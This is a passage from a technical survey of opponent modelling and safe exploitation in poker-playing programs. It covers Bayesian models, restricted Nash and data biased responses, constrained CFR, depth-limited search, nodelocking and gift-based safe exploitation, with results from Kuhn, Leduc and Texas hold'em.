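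The matches lasted 200 hands. In Leduc, against opponents drawn from the prior, all three Bayesian methods won more than an equilibrium strategy and more than Vexbot, an earlier program that modelled opponents by counting. Two of them reached a steady win rate within ten hands. These were the best possible conditions for the Bayesian methods, because the prior was exactly right. In Texas hold'em, Thompson sampling did only about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match.

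A few unlucky showdowns could lead Vexbot to predict that its opponent would always have a winning hand. It then started folding, so it never saw the hands that would have corrected the prediction. The Bayesian methods reduced this problem.

A poor prior can be worse than no model. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) tested a similar method in three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs written by students and three equilibrium strategies. The method came first when its prior was centred on an equilibrium, winning 48 thousandths of a chip a hand compared with 37 for the best equilibrium strategy. It came second to last, losing 54 thousandths of a chip a hand, when the prior was centred on random play.

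### Counting with a fallback

A simpler model uses the observed frequency of each action where the program has data and a fixed rule elsewhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this in an abstraction of limit hold'em, with always calling as the fixed rule. They avoided the problem of hidden cards by recording both players' cards in every hand, which would not be possible at a table.

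The opponent was an overly aggressive program that a best response in the same abstraction could beat by 28 millibets a hand. When the model of this opponent was built from fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, relying more on it made the counter-strategy more exploitable and less profitable, and the counter-strategy could do worse than an equilibrium strategy. Even with a million hands, relying heavily on the model reduced winnings against the real opponent while increasing them against the model. A full best response to a model is fragile because it exploits errors in the model as well as the opponent's mistakes.

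The source of the hands mattered too. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless for this method because they left out too many situations that a counter-strategy might create. Johanson and Bowling got better data from Probe, a player that never folds and calls or raises at random. Probe reaches every situation that the opponent's own play allows, but anyone who played this way for real money would lose a lot of it while collecting the data.

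### Deviation-based best response

Ganzfried and Sandholm replaced the fixed rule with an equilibrium strategy. Their method, deviation-based best response, needs no earlier hands against the opponent and never uses the opponent's private cards. It works as follows:

1. Compute an approximate equilibrium before the match, play it for the first 1,000 hands and count the opponent's actions after each public sequence of bets and cards.
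2. Combine each count with five imaginary observations of equilibrium play. If the equilibrium raises half the time and the opponent has raised three times out of ten, the estimate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or about 37 per cent.
3. Adjust the equilibrium until it matches these frequencies. If the opponent raises too rarely, remove the hands that the equilibrium raises least often.
4. Play a best response to the adjusted strategy, and repeat the calculation every 50 hands.

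The third step is to guess which hands the opponent raises, since their cards are hidden. An opponent who raises 37 per cent of the time could be raising any 37 per cent of hands, but the method assumes that these are roughly the best ones. This assumption is cautious, because an opponent who raises good hands is harder to exploit than one who raises at random.

The table compares the method with the equilibrium program it used for the first 1,000 hands. Each match had 3,000 hands, which the players then replayed with their seats swapped. The last three opponents were among the weakest entrants in the 2008 and 2009 computer poker competitions.

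| Opponent | Equilibrium program won (millibets a hand) | Deviation-based best response won |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 854 | 1,769 |
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
| Always calls | 582 | 930 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

These averages understate the gain from modelling because both programs played the same strategy for the first third of each match. Against Dr. Sahbak, the figures imply about 1,400 millibets a hand after the switch. The gain was smallest against the player who always folds, because nobody can win more than 750 millibets a hand from that player. Ganzfried and Sandholm did not test the method against strong opponents, and suggested using it only when the program is already winning by a large enough margin.

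Against GUS2 and the player who always raises, the win rate fell for several hundred hands after the switch before it began to rise. The equilibrium program had rarely made certain series of raises, so the model still predicted equilibrium replies to them. On hand 1,006, the program raised repeatedly on the last betting round with a very weak ten-high hand because the model predicted that the opponent would fold most weak hands, but the opponent never folded and raised back.

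### Models that never reach the true strategy

Some methods don't correct such mistakes, however many hands they observe. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) calls a method consistent if, as it observes more hands, its model approaches the true strategy of an opponent who never changes strategy. Bayesian methods that choose among a fixed sample of strategies fail this test. In rock-paper-scissors, if no strategy in the sample plays rock more than half the time, no weighted average of them can match an opponent who plays it 80 per cent of the time.

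The method can fail even when an average of the sampled strategies equals the opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent plays each gesture a third of the time and the sample contains three strategies, with probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their simple average is exactly the opponent's strategy. But Bayes' rule concentrates probability on the single strategy that best explains the data, which is the first. After 300 rounds with 100 of each gesture, its probability is 99.8 per cent. The learner then always plays scissors, expecting to win 0.2 a round, but only breaks even on average.

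Ganzfried's remedy is to search all possible strategies for the most probable one. The unknowns are the probabilities $y_r$ that the opponent's own choices follow each sequence of actions r. The program maximises

$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\log y_r + \sum_t \log\Big(\sum_{r \in o_t} q_r\, y_r\Big),$$

where $\alpha_r$ comes from the prior, $o_t$ contains the sequences that fit what the player saw in hand t, and $q_r$ is the relative probability of the cards they require. In the first hand of the Kuhn example, the inner sum is half the probability of betting a jack plus half the probability of betting a king. If every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1, the whole expression is concave. It then has no false peaks, so standard methods can find the maximum efficiently.

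The model approaches the opponent's true strategy only if the player keeps using strategies whose combined results can identify it. Reaching all the opponent's decisions is not enough if the opponent's cards stay hidden, and a best response to the current model may not provide the necessary evidence.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. By the end it was earning 0.573 chips per hand, compared with 0.576 for a best response to the true strategy and 0.557 for a sampled Bayesian best response. The most profitable equilibrium strategy earned 0.173. The sampling methods had only ten strategies to choose from, far fewer than the 1,000 that Southey and colleagues used, so the difference might be smaller in a fairer comparison.

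A model of the opponent's strategy could also provide estimates that plain CFR lacks at a real table, of what would have happened if the player had acted differently. If the first player bets a king and the opponent folds, the model can estimate what would have happened after a check. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) develops two further methods for learning from partial observations. With enough exploration, the model from one of them eventually predicts everything the player could observe as accurately as the true strategy would. Opponents who adapt remain a subject for future work.

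### Safe observation capacity

Exploration can be expensive, so Guo asks how much a player can learn while keeping a guaranteed minimum result. The player starts with a near-equilibrium blueprint and allows its worst-case average to fall by at most ρ. If S(ρ) is the set of strategies that respect this limit, the safe observation capacity of an opponent's information set I is

$$\kappa_\rho(I) = \max_{x \in S(\rho)} \omega_x(I),$$

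where $\omega_x(I)$ is the part of the reach probability that comes from the cards and the player's own strategy x.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker wants to know how often the opponent calls a bet with a queen. If the first player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability γ, the opponent faces a bet while holding a queen in (α + γ)/6 of hands. With no allowance for losses, the most informative equilibrium bets every king and a third of jacks, for a capacity of 2/9. Betting more jacks provides more evidence but loses money if the opponent always calls with queens. With an allowance of ρ for losses, the payoff formula gives a capacity of 2/9 + ρ/2. This reaches its maximum of 1/3 when ρ is 2/9 and the player bets every jack.

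Guo proves that capacity always grows in this way, along straight segments that never get steeper, so the first part of the allowance adds at least as much information as any later part of the same size. The number of hands needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to capacity if the player can take every hand in which the opponent continues to a showdown and can estimate, at least as fast, how often the opponent reaches the decision. In the Kuhn example, betting every jack would reduce that number by a third. The player can then use subtraction to work out how often the opponent folds, as with the 200 missing queens.

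Guo tested this on a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, with a million hands per match and an allowance of half a chip a hand. The program used 200,000 hands to look for unusual betting frequencies and 800,000 to play safe strategies that revealed the cards behind them. It then computed the response with the best guaranteed result against every opponent strategy consistent with the data. Against an opponent who folded too often on the last round, using public actions alone guaranteed a gain of 0.485 chips a hand over the blueprint's worst case, and adding the revealed cards raised this to 0.692. The actual gain rose from 0.688 to 0.810, so public actions alone had already provided most of it. A player who knew the opponent's strategy and kept to the same allowance could have gained 0.828.

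They provided none against an opponent who folded strong hands too often and weak hands too rarely, in proportions that left every public frequency unchanged. Safe strategies that revealed cards detected this opponent in all 30 simulations and raised no false alarms in 30 control runs. The guaranteed result rose from −0.065 to 0.655 chips a hand. The limit on losses holds even if the opponent changes strategy, but the estimates depend on the opponent playing the same way for the whole million hands. A person playing 2,400 hands a day would need more than a year to play that many.

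## Computing counter-strategies with a partly fixed opponent

A program with a model of its opponent can play a best response to that model, but this may perform badly if the model is even slightly wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how badly it performs and proposed a compromise that CFR can compute, in which the simulated opponent follows the model only part of the time.

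### Best responses against the wrong opponent

Johanson and colleagues built counter-strategies to seven limit hold'em programs. They typically had each program play 5 million hands against a player that called and raised at random, then counted the program's actions at each information set of an abstraction. They used the action frequencies as a model of the program, with calling as the default where they had no data. The counter-strategy, known as a frequentist best response, was a best response to this model within the abstraction.

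Each counter-strategy beat the program it was built for, often by a lot. The counter-strategy for A60, a failed experiment in exploitative play, won 2,170 millibets a hand from A60, almost three times what A60 would have lost by always folding. A near-equilibrium strategy that CFR had computed in the same abstraction won only 93. But the counter-strategies for the other six programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand.

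Small differences between opponents also affected how much a counter-strategy won. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same equilibrium algorithm and abstraction, and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 millibets a hand against it, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239.

### Restricted Nash response

The compromise is called a restricted Nash response. Each hand of the modified game begins with a coin toss. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand; otherwise it may play anything. The learner doesn't see the result, so it must use the same strategy in both cases.

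CFR needs little change to solve this game. The learner's counterfactual value for an action becomes a weighted average of two ordinary ones:

$$v_1(I,a) = p\,v_1^{\text{model}}(I,a) + (1-p)\,v_1^{\text{free}}(I,a).$$

The free opponent also learns with CFR, from the hands in which it has a choice. Both players minimise regret in a two-player zero-sum game, so their average strategies approach an equilibrium of the modified game. The learner's half of this equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. It maximises

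$$p\,u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_{\text{model}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

because the free opponent learns to do as much damage as possible.

If p is 0, the model has no influence and the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. If p is 1, the free opponent never plays and the result is a best response to the model, as it is whenever CFR faces a fixed player. Even a little freedom can matter. The Kuhn learner trained against a player who never bluffed had no chance to learn to call a bet with a king. A free opponent could bet weaker cards, and the learner would find out that folding kings is a mistake.

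Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. If one did, it would have a higher first term in the expression above and a second term at least as high, so the restricted response would not maximise the expression.

The choice of p also limits the risk. Let G be the gain over the game value v against the model, and E the exploitability. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v in both cases, so the restricted response must satisfy

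$$p(v+G) + (1-p)(v-E) \ge v, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,G.$$

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out this relationship in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. The learner risks no more than it stands to gain when p is 0.5, but may risk up to nine times as much as it stands to gain when p is 0.9.

### Why it beats a simple mixture

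A simpler compromise is to toss a coin before each hand to choose between the best response and an equilibrium strategy. This reduces gain and risk in the same proportion. A restricted response can do better because some of the opponent's mistakes are safer to exploit than others.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker makes two mistakes, bluffing with every jack after a check and folding every queen to a bet. The first player can exploit the bluffs by calling with every queen, and the folds by betting every jack. In a restricted response, the opponent plays this way with probability p and freely otherwise, so it bluffs with at least a fraction p of jacks and calls with at most 1 − p of queens. Both fractions are 1/3 at equilibrium. Calling with every queen therefore becomes profitable once p exceeds 1/3, and betting every jack becomes profitable once 1 − p falls below 1/3, that is, once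 p exceeds 2/3.

| p | First player's strategy | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Calls with every queen, never bets first | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Above 2/3 | Also bets every jack | 7/18 | 4/9 |

Exploiting the bluffs gains 2/9 of a chip a hand at a risk of 1/9. Exploiting the folds as well gains another 1/6, but adds 1/3 to the risk. A simple mixture could play the best response only a quarter of the time if it had to keep its exploitability to 1/9, and it would gain about 0.10 of a chip instead of 0.22.

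In larger games, as p rises, winnings at first increase steeply relative to exploitability and then level off. Johanson and colleagues found that moving back from a full best response in hold'em greatly reduced exploitability while giving up little of the winnings. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) reports that in smaller games, values of p from 0.5 to 0.8 gave a noticeable gain for a small rise in exploitability. In every game except liar's dice, the trade-off changed sharply when p exceeded 0.97.

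### Restricted responses in hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed a restricted response to each of the seven programs, choosing p so that exploitability within the abstraction was about 100 millibets a hand. Each response took less than a day to compute on one processor. The table shows how these and the earlier best responses did in the full game, in millibets a hand. "Others" is the average against the other six programs and the near-equilibrium strategy.

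| Built to beat | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted: target | Restricted: others | Near-equilibrium: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

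The restricted responses won more from their targets than the near-equilibrium strategy did, and on average they also beat the other opponents. Against S1239 and S1399, they did about as well as the best responses, and using the response built for the other program reduced winnings by only about 6 millibets a hand. These two programs shared most of the weaknesses that the restricted responses exploited.

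Limiting exploitability cut winnings against A60 by almost three quarters. Against the other opponents, the restricted response to A60 won an average of only 7 millibets a hand, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium strategy. A player who isn't confident of facing A60 might therefore do better with the near-equilibrium strategy.

### Data biased response

Using a single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable, but a program has many observations of common situations and few or none of rare ones. Johanson and Bowling tested restricted Nash responses and found that relying on a model built from fewer than 100,000 hands could do worse than playing an equilibrium strategy. Raising p increased the program's reliance on the parts of the model that were guesses as much as on the parts based on observations.

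Their solution, data biased response, sets a separate probability P(I) at each of the opponent's information sets. The opponent then plays

$$\sigma_2(I,a) = P(I)\,\sigma_{\text{model}}(I,a) + \big(1-P(I)\big)\,\sigma_2'(I,a),$$

where σ₂′ is a strategy the opponent chooses freely. If the program has never seen the opponent at an information set, P(I) is 0, and the opponent can do whatever is worst for the learner there. The model no longer needs a default action.

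Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for turning the number of observations into P(I). Each rule's output is multiplied by a maximum that the user sets, which is 1 in the table. The table's last two columns apply the rules to a Kuhn opponent who has folded every queen so far. They assume that the learner sees folded cards and that the opponent is otherwise free. The learner starts bluffing with every jack once the opponent can call with less than a third of queens.

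| Rule | P after 1 observation | P after 4 | P after 10 | Folded queens needed | Chance that an equilibrium player folds that many in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Curve, n/(1 + n) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 3 | 30% |
| Linear up to 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 | 6% |
| Ten-step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2% |

The one-step rule gives full weight to a single observation, so it often treats a chance action as a habit. It also overfitted in the hold'em tests: as its maximum rose, the counter-strategy won less from the real opponent. The rule never uses a default action, so the overfitting must have come from inaccurate frequencies. The other three rules did not overfit, even with a maximum of 1.

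The linear rule also worked with little data. With 100 or 1,000 recorded hands, its counter-strategies won only slightly more than an equilibrium strategy, but they were also only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1. Records of the opponent playing against itself, which had been useless for restricted Nash responses, produced useful counter-strategies, though records of it playing against the random player still worked better.

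The curve rule has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the learner's prior is worth at most one imaginary observation at each information set, and the action in that observation is unspecified. After three observed folds with a queen, an imaginary call would put the calling rate at a quarter. Johanson and Bowling proved that the curve rule gives the strategy with the best worst-case result over all such priors. A larger imaginary sample would produce a more cautious strategy.

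All four rules depend on how much data the program has, not on how recent it is. A model based on plenty of data can therefore become wrong when the opponent changes style. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) also mixes the model in at each decision, but uses a schedule to set how much to trust the model during the match.

### Sampling and smaller records

Ponsen and colleagues combined restricted responses with outcome sampling, drawing the opponent's actions from the model whenever the opponent had to follow it. In small games, this approached the solution faster than methods that visit the whole tree, especially early on. That early speed would help a program that learns during a match.

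They also needed fewer hands to build a model. They used about 20,000 hands to train decision trees that predict an action from a few features of the situation, rather than counting actions at each information set. The features were the player's seat, three totals of bets and raises, and the strength group of the player's cards when known. The trees could therefore use hands from one situation to predict actions in similar ones.

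Their opponents were Poki, a rule-based program designed for games with several players, and Sparbot, which is PsOpti4 under its commercial name. They set p to 0.75 at every information set. The table shows results in millibets per hand over 10,000 hands, for abstractions with 10 or 100 card groups.

| Opponent | Equilibrium, 10 groups | Restricted, 10 groups | Equilibrium, 100 groups | Restricted, 100 groups |
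|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poki | 59 | 369 | 191 | 482 |
| Sparbot | −91 | −39 | 46 | 61 |

Each result has an estimated standard deviation of 60, so the gains against Poki are clear, but those against Sparbot could be luck. Against Poki, the restricted response with 10 card groups won almost twice as much as the equilibrium strategy did with 100, so even a rough model of the opponent helped more than a finer abstraction.

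### Constraints instead of a model

Johanson and Bowling needed to see both players' cards in every hand. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2019) shows how to use hands in which folded cards stay hidden. Its method uses the data to rule out unlikely opponent strategies and then prepares for the most damaging one that remains, rather than estimating a single strategy.

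It first plays against the opponent, choosing at random among actions other than folding. It then calculates confidence intervals for the probability of being dealt a particular hand and seeing a particular series of bets and public cards, and for the probability of reaching each possible showdown.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has bet a king 600 times and the opponent has called with a queen in 40 of those hands. The opponent would have held a queen in about half of them, so the calling rate is about 13 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 19 per cent. The simulated opponent may choose any rate in this range. Every rate in it is below a third, so the learner should bluff with every jack. With fewer hands, the range might include a third, and the learner would have no reason to leave equilibrium on this evidence.

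Constrained CFR gives each limit a penalty weight λ. If the constrained player's strategy on iteration t breaks the limit by $f(\sigma^t)$, the weight changes to

$$\lambda^{t+1} = \max\!\big(\lambda^t + \alpha^t f(\sigma^t),\; 0\big),$$

where $\alpha^t$ is a step size. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from the counterfactual values of actions that contribute to the violation, then applies regret matching as usual. The weight keeps rising while the player breaks the limit and falls when the player stays inside it. With a suitable cap on the weights, the average strategies approach the best ones that satisfy all the limits, at the same 1/√T rate as ordinary CFR. In the poker experiments, the separate intervals often contradicted one another slightly, but the cap on the penalties still let the algorithm find a sensible compromise.

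Davis and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em against a strategy from a simplified version of the game. With 99 per cent intervals, the counter-strategy did better than an equilibrium strategy after fewer than 100 observed hands on average, and after fewer than 200 in all ten runs. With narrower intervals, results were worse and less predictable at first but improved faster later. At every width they tried, winnings approached those of a best response as the number of hands grew.

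Ganzfried and Sandholm's deviation-based method also works with hidden cards, but it has to guess which hands explain an unusual betting frequency. With interval constraints, the learner instead assumes whichever hands would hurt it most. However, the simulated opponent must stay within the intervals, while a restricted Nash response includes an opponent who may do anything. If the real opponent changes strategy, the constraints no longer limit the learner's losses.

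### Restricted responses during play

No-limit hold'em is too large for any of these methods to solve, so Milec and colleagues combined them with search during play. Their simplest method, the continual depth-limited best response, assumes that the opponent follows the model up to a certain depth. Beyond that depth, it uses a value function like DeepStack's, which assumes that both sides play an equilibrium strategy. The program can therefore respond to a new opponent model without training a new network.

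In Leduc hold'em, against an opponent who chose actions at random, a program that looked one action ahead gained 74 per cent of what a full best response would gain, and one that looked three actions ahead gained 96 per cent. The most profitable equilibrium strategy gained 33 per cent. Looking further ahead did not always help, because a program may exploit an early mistake and miss a larger one later.

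Milec and colleagues also tested the method in no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, whose developer gave them its strategy. Using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, the method won 1,774 ± 137 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than twice what Slumbot would have lost by always folding. Local best response, which had failed to beat DeepStack, won 1,388 ± 150. Conditions were as favourable to exploitation as possible, because the model of Slumbot was exact and the exploiting program had no protection against any other opponent.

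Adding that protection requires a free opponent, which creates a problem for re-solving. Ordinary safe re-solving only has to stop the opponent from gaining, so the opt-out doesn't need to measure a loss precisely. A restricted response deliberately accepts some risk, so its opt-out does need to measure the loss precisely. In one of Milec and colleagues' examples, the learner would lose 3 against the free opponent by taking a risky action. The usual opt-out gives a loss of 3.5, and a common alternative gives 2. Overestimating the loss would make the learner miss profitable risks, and underestimating it would make the learner more exploitable than the user intended.

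They solved this by including the path from the start of the game in every search, with a value function for the branches that leave it. Each search therefore grows as the game goes on, which is manageable in poker but impractical in long games such as Stratego. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability at p = 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of the gain, although the guarantee allows it to equal the gain. The learner could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. But with an inaccurate value function, exploitability could exceed the gain when the opponent was already close to equilibrium.

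### Mistakes beyond the search

A value function based on equilibrium play doesn't reflect any mistakes the opponent makes after the depth limit. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) demonstrate this in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* with a game of battleships on a two-by-two grid. Each player hides a one-square ship, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so putting the ship there guarantees a win. But if the search covers only the placement of the ships, the value function is based on equilibrium shooting afterwards and gives the corner no higher value than the other squares. The 2021 best-response method had a win rate of 0.25 when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, and 1 when it looked three ahead.

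Like Pluribus, the newer method gives each player a short list of strategies for the rest of the game, and each player picks one at the depth limit. In the copy of the game where the opponent must follow the model, the model is the only strategy on the opponent's list. The search can then estimate the value of later mistakes by simulating the rest of the game. In the battleships example, this method won every time at every depth.

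In Leduc hold'em, one opponent only checked or folded in the first betting round and only bet or called in the second. The older method won 1 chip a hand from this player, and the newer one won 2.3. The older method accounted for the fact that a bet would win the ante at once, but not for the fact that the opponent would call with any hand in the second round. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the difference was much smaller (2.54 chips compared with 2.48).

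The method gives an exact restricted response if the lists include every undominated strategy, but even a mid-sized game of battleships would need about 10²⁵ such strategies. In Leduc, when the learner's list had only one passive and one aggressive strategy, the learner could not find an unexploitable strategy at any value of p. The method also needs a model that predicts the opponent's play to the end of the game, including in rare situations, where data is scarcest.

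### Nodelocking

Many poker players use a manual version of these techniques called nodelocking. A commercial solver normally computes an equilibrium for a situation the user enters. With nodelocking, the user also fixes how often the opponent takes each action at one or more decisions, perhaps because the opponent seems to fold too often there. The solver then computes the best play for both sides everywhere else.

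Locking some of the opponent's decisions is equivalent to computing a data biased response with P(I) set to 1 at those decisions and 0 at all others. The opponent can still adjust elsewhere to limit the damage but cannot correct a locked mistake, so the solver can exploit even a tiny one heavily.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the user believes that the second player calls a bet with 30 per cent of queens, slightly below the equilibrium frequency of one third, and locks that frequency. The solver will recommend betting every jack, because each bluff makes a small profit on average and the locked opponent cannot start calling more often. If the user is right, this strategy gains 1/60 of a chip per hand over equilibrium. If the opponent actually calls with 40 per cent of queens, the strategy loses 1/30 of a chip per hand, and if the opponent calls with all of them, it loses 1/3, twenty times the expected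 gain.

Partly locking the decision would avoid this. If the simulated opponent followed the user's estimate three quarters of the time and was otherwise free, it could call with up to 47.5 per cent of queens. That range includes a third, so the solver would stay at equilibrium. If the user believed the opponent never called with a queen, the same partial lock would allow calls with at most 25 per cent of queens, and the solver would still recommend betting every jack.

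## Limiting losses while exploiting an opponent

A restricted response makes exploitation less risky, but a player who uses one can still earn less than the game value. On a single hand, this risk is unavoidable because every non-equilibrium strategy earns less than that value against some opponent. In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that even over a whole match, no player could try to exploit an opponent and still be sure of earning the game value, but they later disproved this.

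### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proposes tracking the gifts a player receives from an opponent. A gift is a mistake that loses the opponent chips even against an equilibrium strategy. The player can later risk the same amount to exploit the opponent, and if the risk goes badly, the player's expected total for the match is still at least the game value.

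Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, restate the condition for safe exploitation, which is that the player must have at least one equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. Rock-paper-scissors never meets this condition, because every strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium and is therefore a best response to it. The condition also fails in Kuhn poker against a second player who folds every queen but otherwise plays the equilibrium, so the first player can't pursue the available profit of 1/6 of a chip a hand without risking a result below the game value.

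By contrast, the second player makes a gift by failing to bet a king after a check. Suppose the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every king and a third of jacks, and calls with two thirds of queens. Betting the king would win an extra chip from each of those calls. The first player holds a queen against a king in a sixth of deals, so the mistake gives away 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 of a chip per hand.

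The account k starts at zero. After hand t, the player updates it by

$$k^{t+1} = k^t + u(\sigma^t, \tau^t) - v,$$

where σᵗ is the player's strategy, v is the game value, and τᵗ is the most damaging opponent strategy that fits the card and actions in that hand. This version requires the opponent to show their card after every hand. In the example below, the first player saves up until k reaches 2/9, the exploitability of a strategy that bets every jack and otherwise stays the same.

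| Hand | First player | Second player | Change in k | New k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks a queen | Checks a king | +1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | Bets a king | Folds a queen | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | Checks a jack | Checks a king | +1/9 | 2/9 |
| 4 (betting every jack) | Bets a jack | Folds a queen | +1/9 | 1/3 |
| 5 (betting every jack) | Checks a queen | Checks a jack | −2/9 | 1/9 |

On hand 2 the fold adds nothing to the account, because the first player is still at equilibrium. On hand 4 the same fold is worth 1/9, because it makes the extra bluffs profitable. On hand 5 the account falls although nothing went wrong. The second player didn't face a bet while holding a queen, so the first player has to assume that the second player would have called.

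This caution gives up much of the possible profit. Against someone who folds every queen, betting every jack actually gains 1/9 of a chip a hand over the game value. But the second player faces a bet with a queen in only a third of hands, so without further gifts the account falls by an average of 1/9 (1/3 × 1/9 − 2/3 × 2/9 = −1/9). The exploiting player soon has to return to equilibrium play and wait for more gifts.

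The guarantee follows from two facts. The account never goes below zero, because the player never uses a strategy with exploitability above k. On average, it never grows faster than the player's real advantage over the game value, because τᵗ is at least as damaging to the player as the opponent's actual strategy. The player's real advantage over the match therefore can't be negative on average. An opponent who pretends to be weak can win back at most what they lost by pretending. If the pretence loses them nothing, as when they fold queens against an equilibrium strategy, it adds nothing to the account.

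Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed several ways to use the balance k. One algorithm waits until k is at least the exploitability of a best response to its opponent model, and another waits until k is large enough to play that response on every remaining hand. A third uses any positive balance immediately, playing the most profitable strategy with exploitability of at most k. After hand 5, for example, it could bet up to two thirds of its jacks. In their Kuhn poker experiments, the more aggressive safe algorithms did better than simply playing the best equilibrium strategy for each opponent. Against strong opponents who changed strategy, all the safe algorithms did better than an unrestricted best response.

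An earlier method, developed by Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling in 2004, adds a small allowance to the account every round, such as β/t on round t, instead of relying on gifts. With β = 1, the allowances add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.0075 a round. The player may therefore finish below the game value, but the possible average shortfall approaches zero as the match gets longer.

Gift accounting also requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. The worst case is an opponent who always plays scissors, for an average of −1/4. If the opponent shows rock, the player's strategy averages 1/4, which counts as a gift of 1/2. If the opponent shows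 paper, it averages 0, for a gift of 1/4. After one of each, the account holds 3/4, enough to play a single gesture for one round. The lower standard produces more gifts, but it guarantees only that the player loses no more than 1/4 a round on average.

### Exploitation during subgame re-solving

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, apply a similar standard to each strategy separately. They call a method "adaptation safe" if its new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. The rock-paper-scissors player above could switch to playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Exploitability would stay at 1/4, but the average payoff against an opponent who always plays scissors would rise from −1/4 to 1/4. The player needs no winnings from earlier rounds to do this, but it's possible only because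 the starting strategy was already exploitable.

Their method, OX-Search, exploits the opponent during subgame re-solving. For each hand I that the opponent might hold, let m(I) be how much less the opponent could win from here than the blueprint allows, and let $\hat p(I)$ be the model's estimate of how likely that hand is. OX-Search solves

$$\max \sum_I \hat p(I)\,m(I) \quad \text{subject to } m(I) \ge 0 \text{ for every } I.$$

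Ordinary safe re-solving has the same constraints. The opponent model only determines which of the permitted strategies the program prefers.

Safe Exploitation Search (SES), which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, treats safety as part of the objective instead. It maximises

$$\alpha \sum_I \hat p(I)\,m(I) + (1-\alpha)\min_I m(I),$$

where the user sets α between 0 and 1. A large enough gain on likely hands can therefore justify a loss on an unlikely one.

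Brown and Sandholm's coin game shows the difference. The first player sees the coin and either sells it or plays on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses heads or tails. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the coin shows heads nine times out of ten when the first player plays on.

| Second player's method | Probability of guessing heads | Average per guess against this opponent | Most any first player could average per game |
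|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| SES, α below 5/9 | 5/8 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| OX-Search | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| SES, α above 5/9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

OX-Search takes exactly as much risk as the blueprint. SES is safer than the blueprint at low values of α, but switches to always guessing heads once α exceeds 5/9. This supports Ge and colleagues' criticism that an SES strategy may be less safe than the blueprint.

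Liu and colleagues do prove a limit on exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability} \le \varepsilon^* + \frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha}.$$

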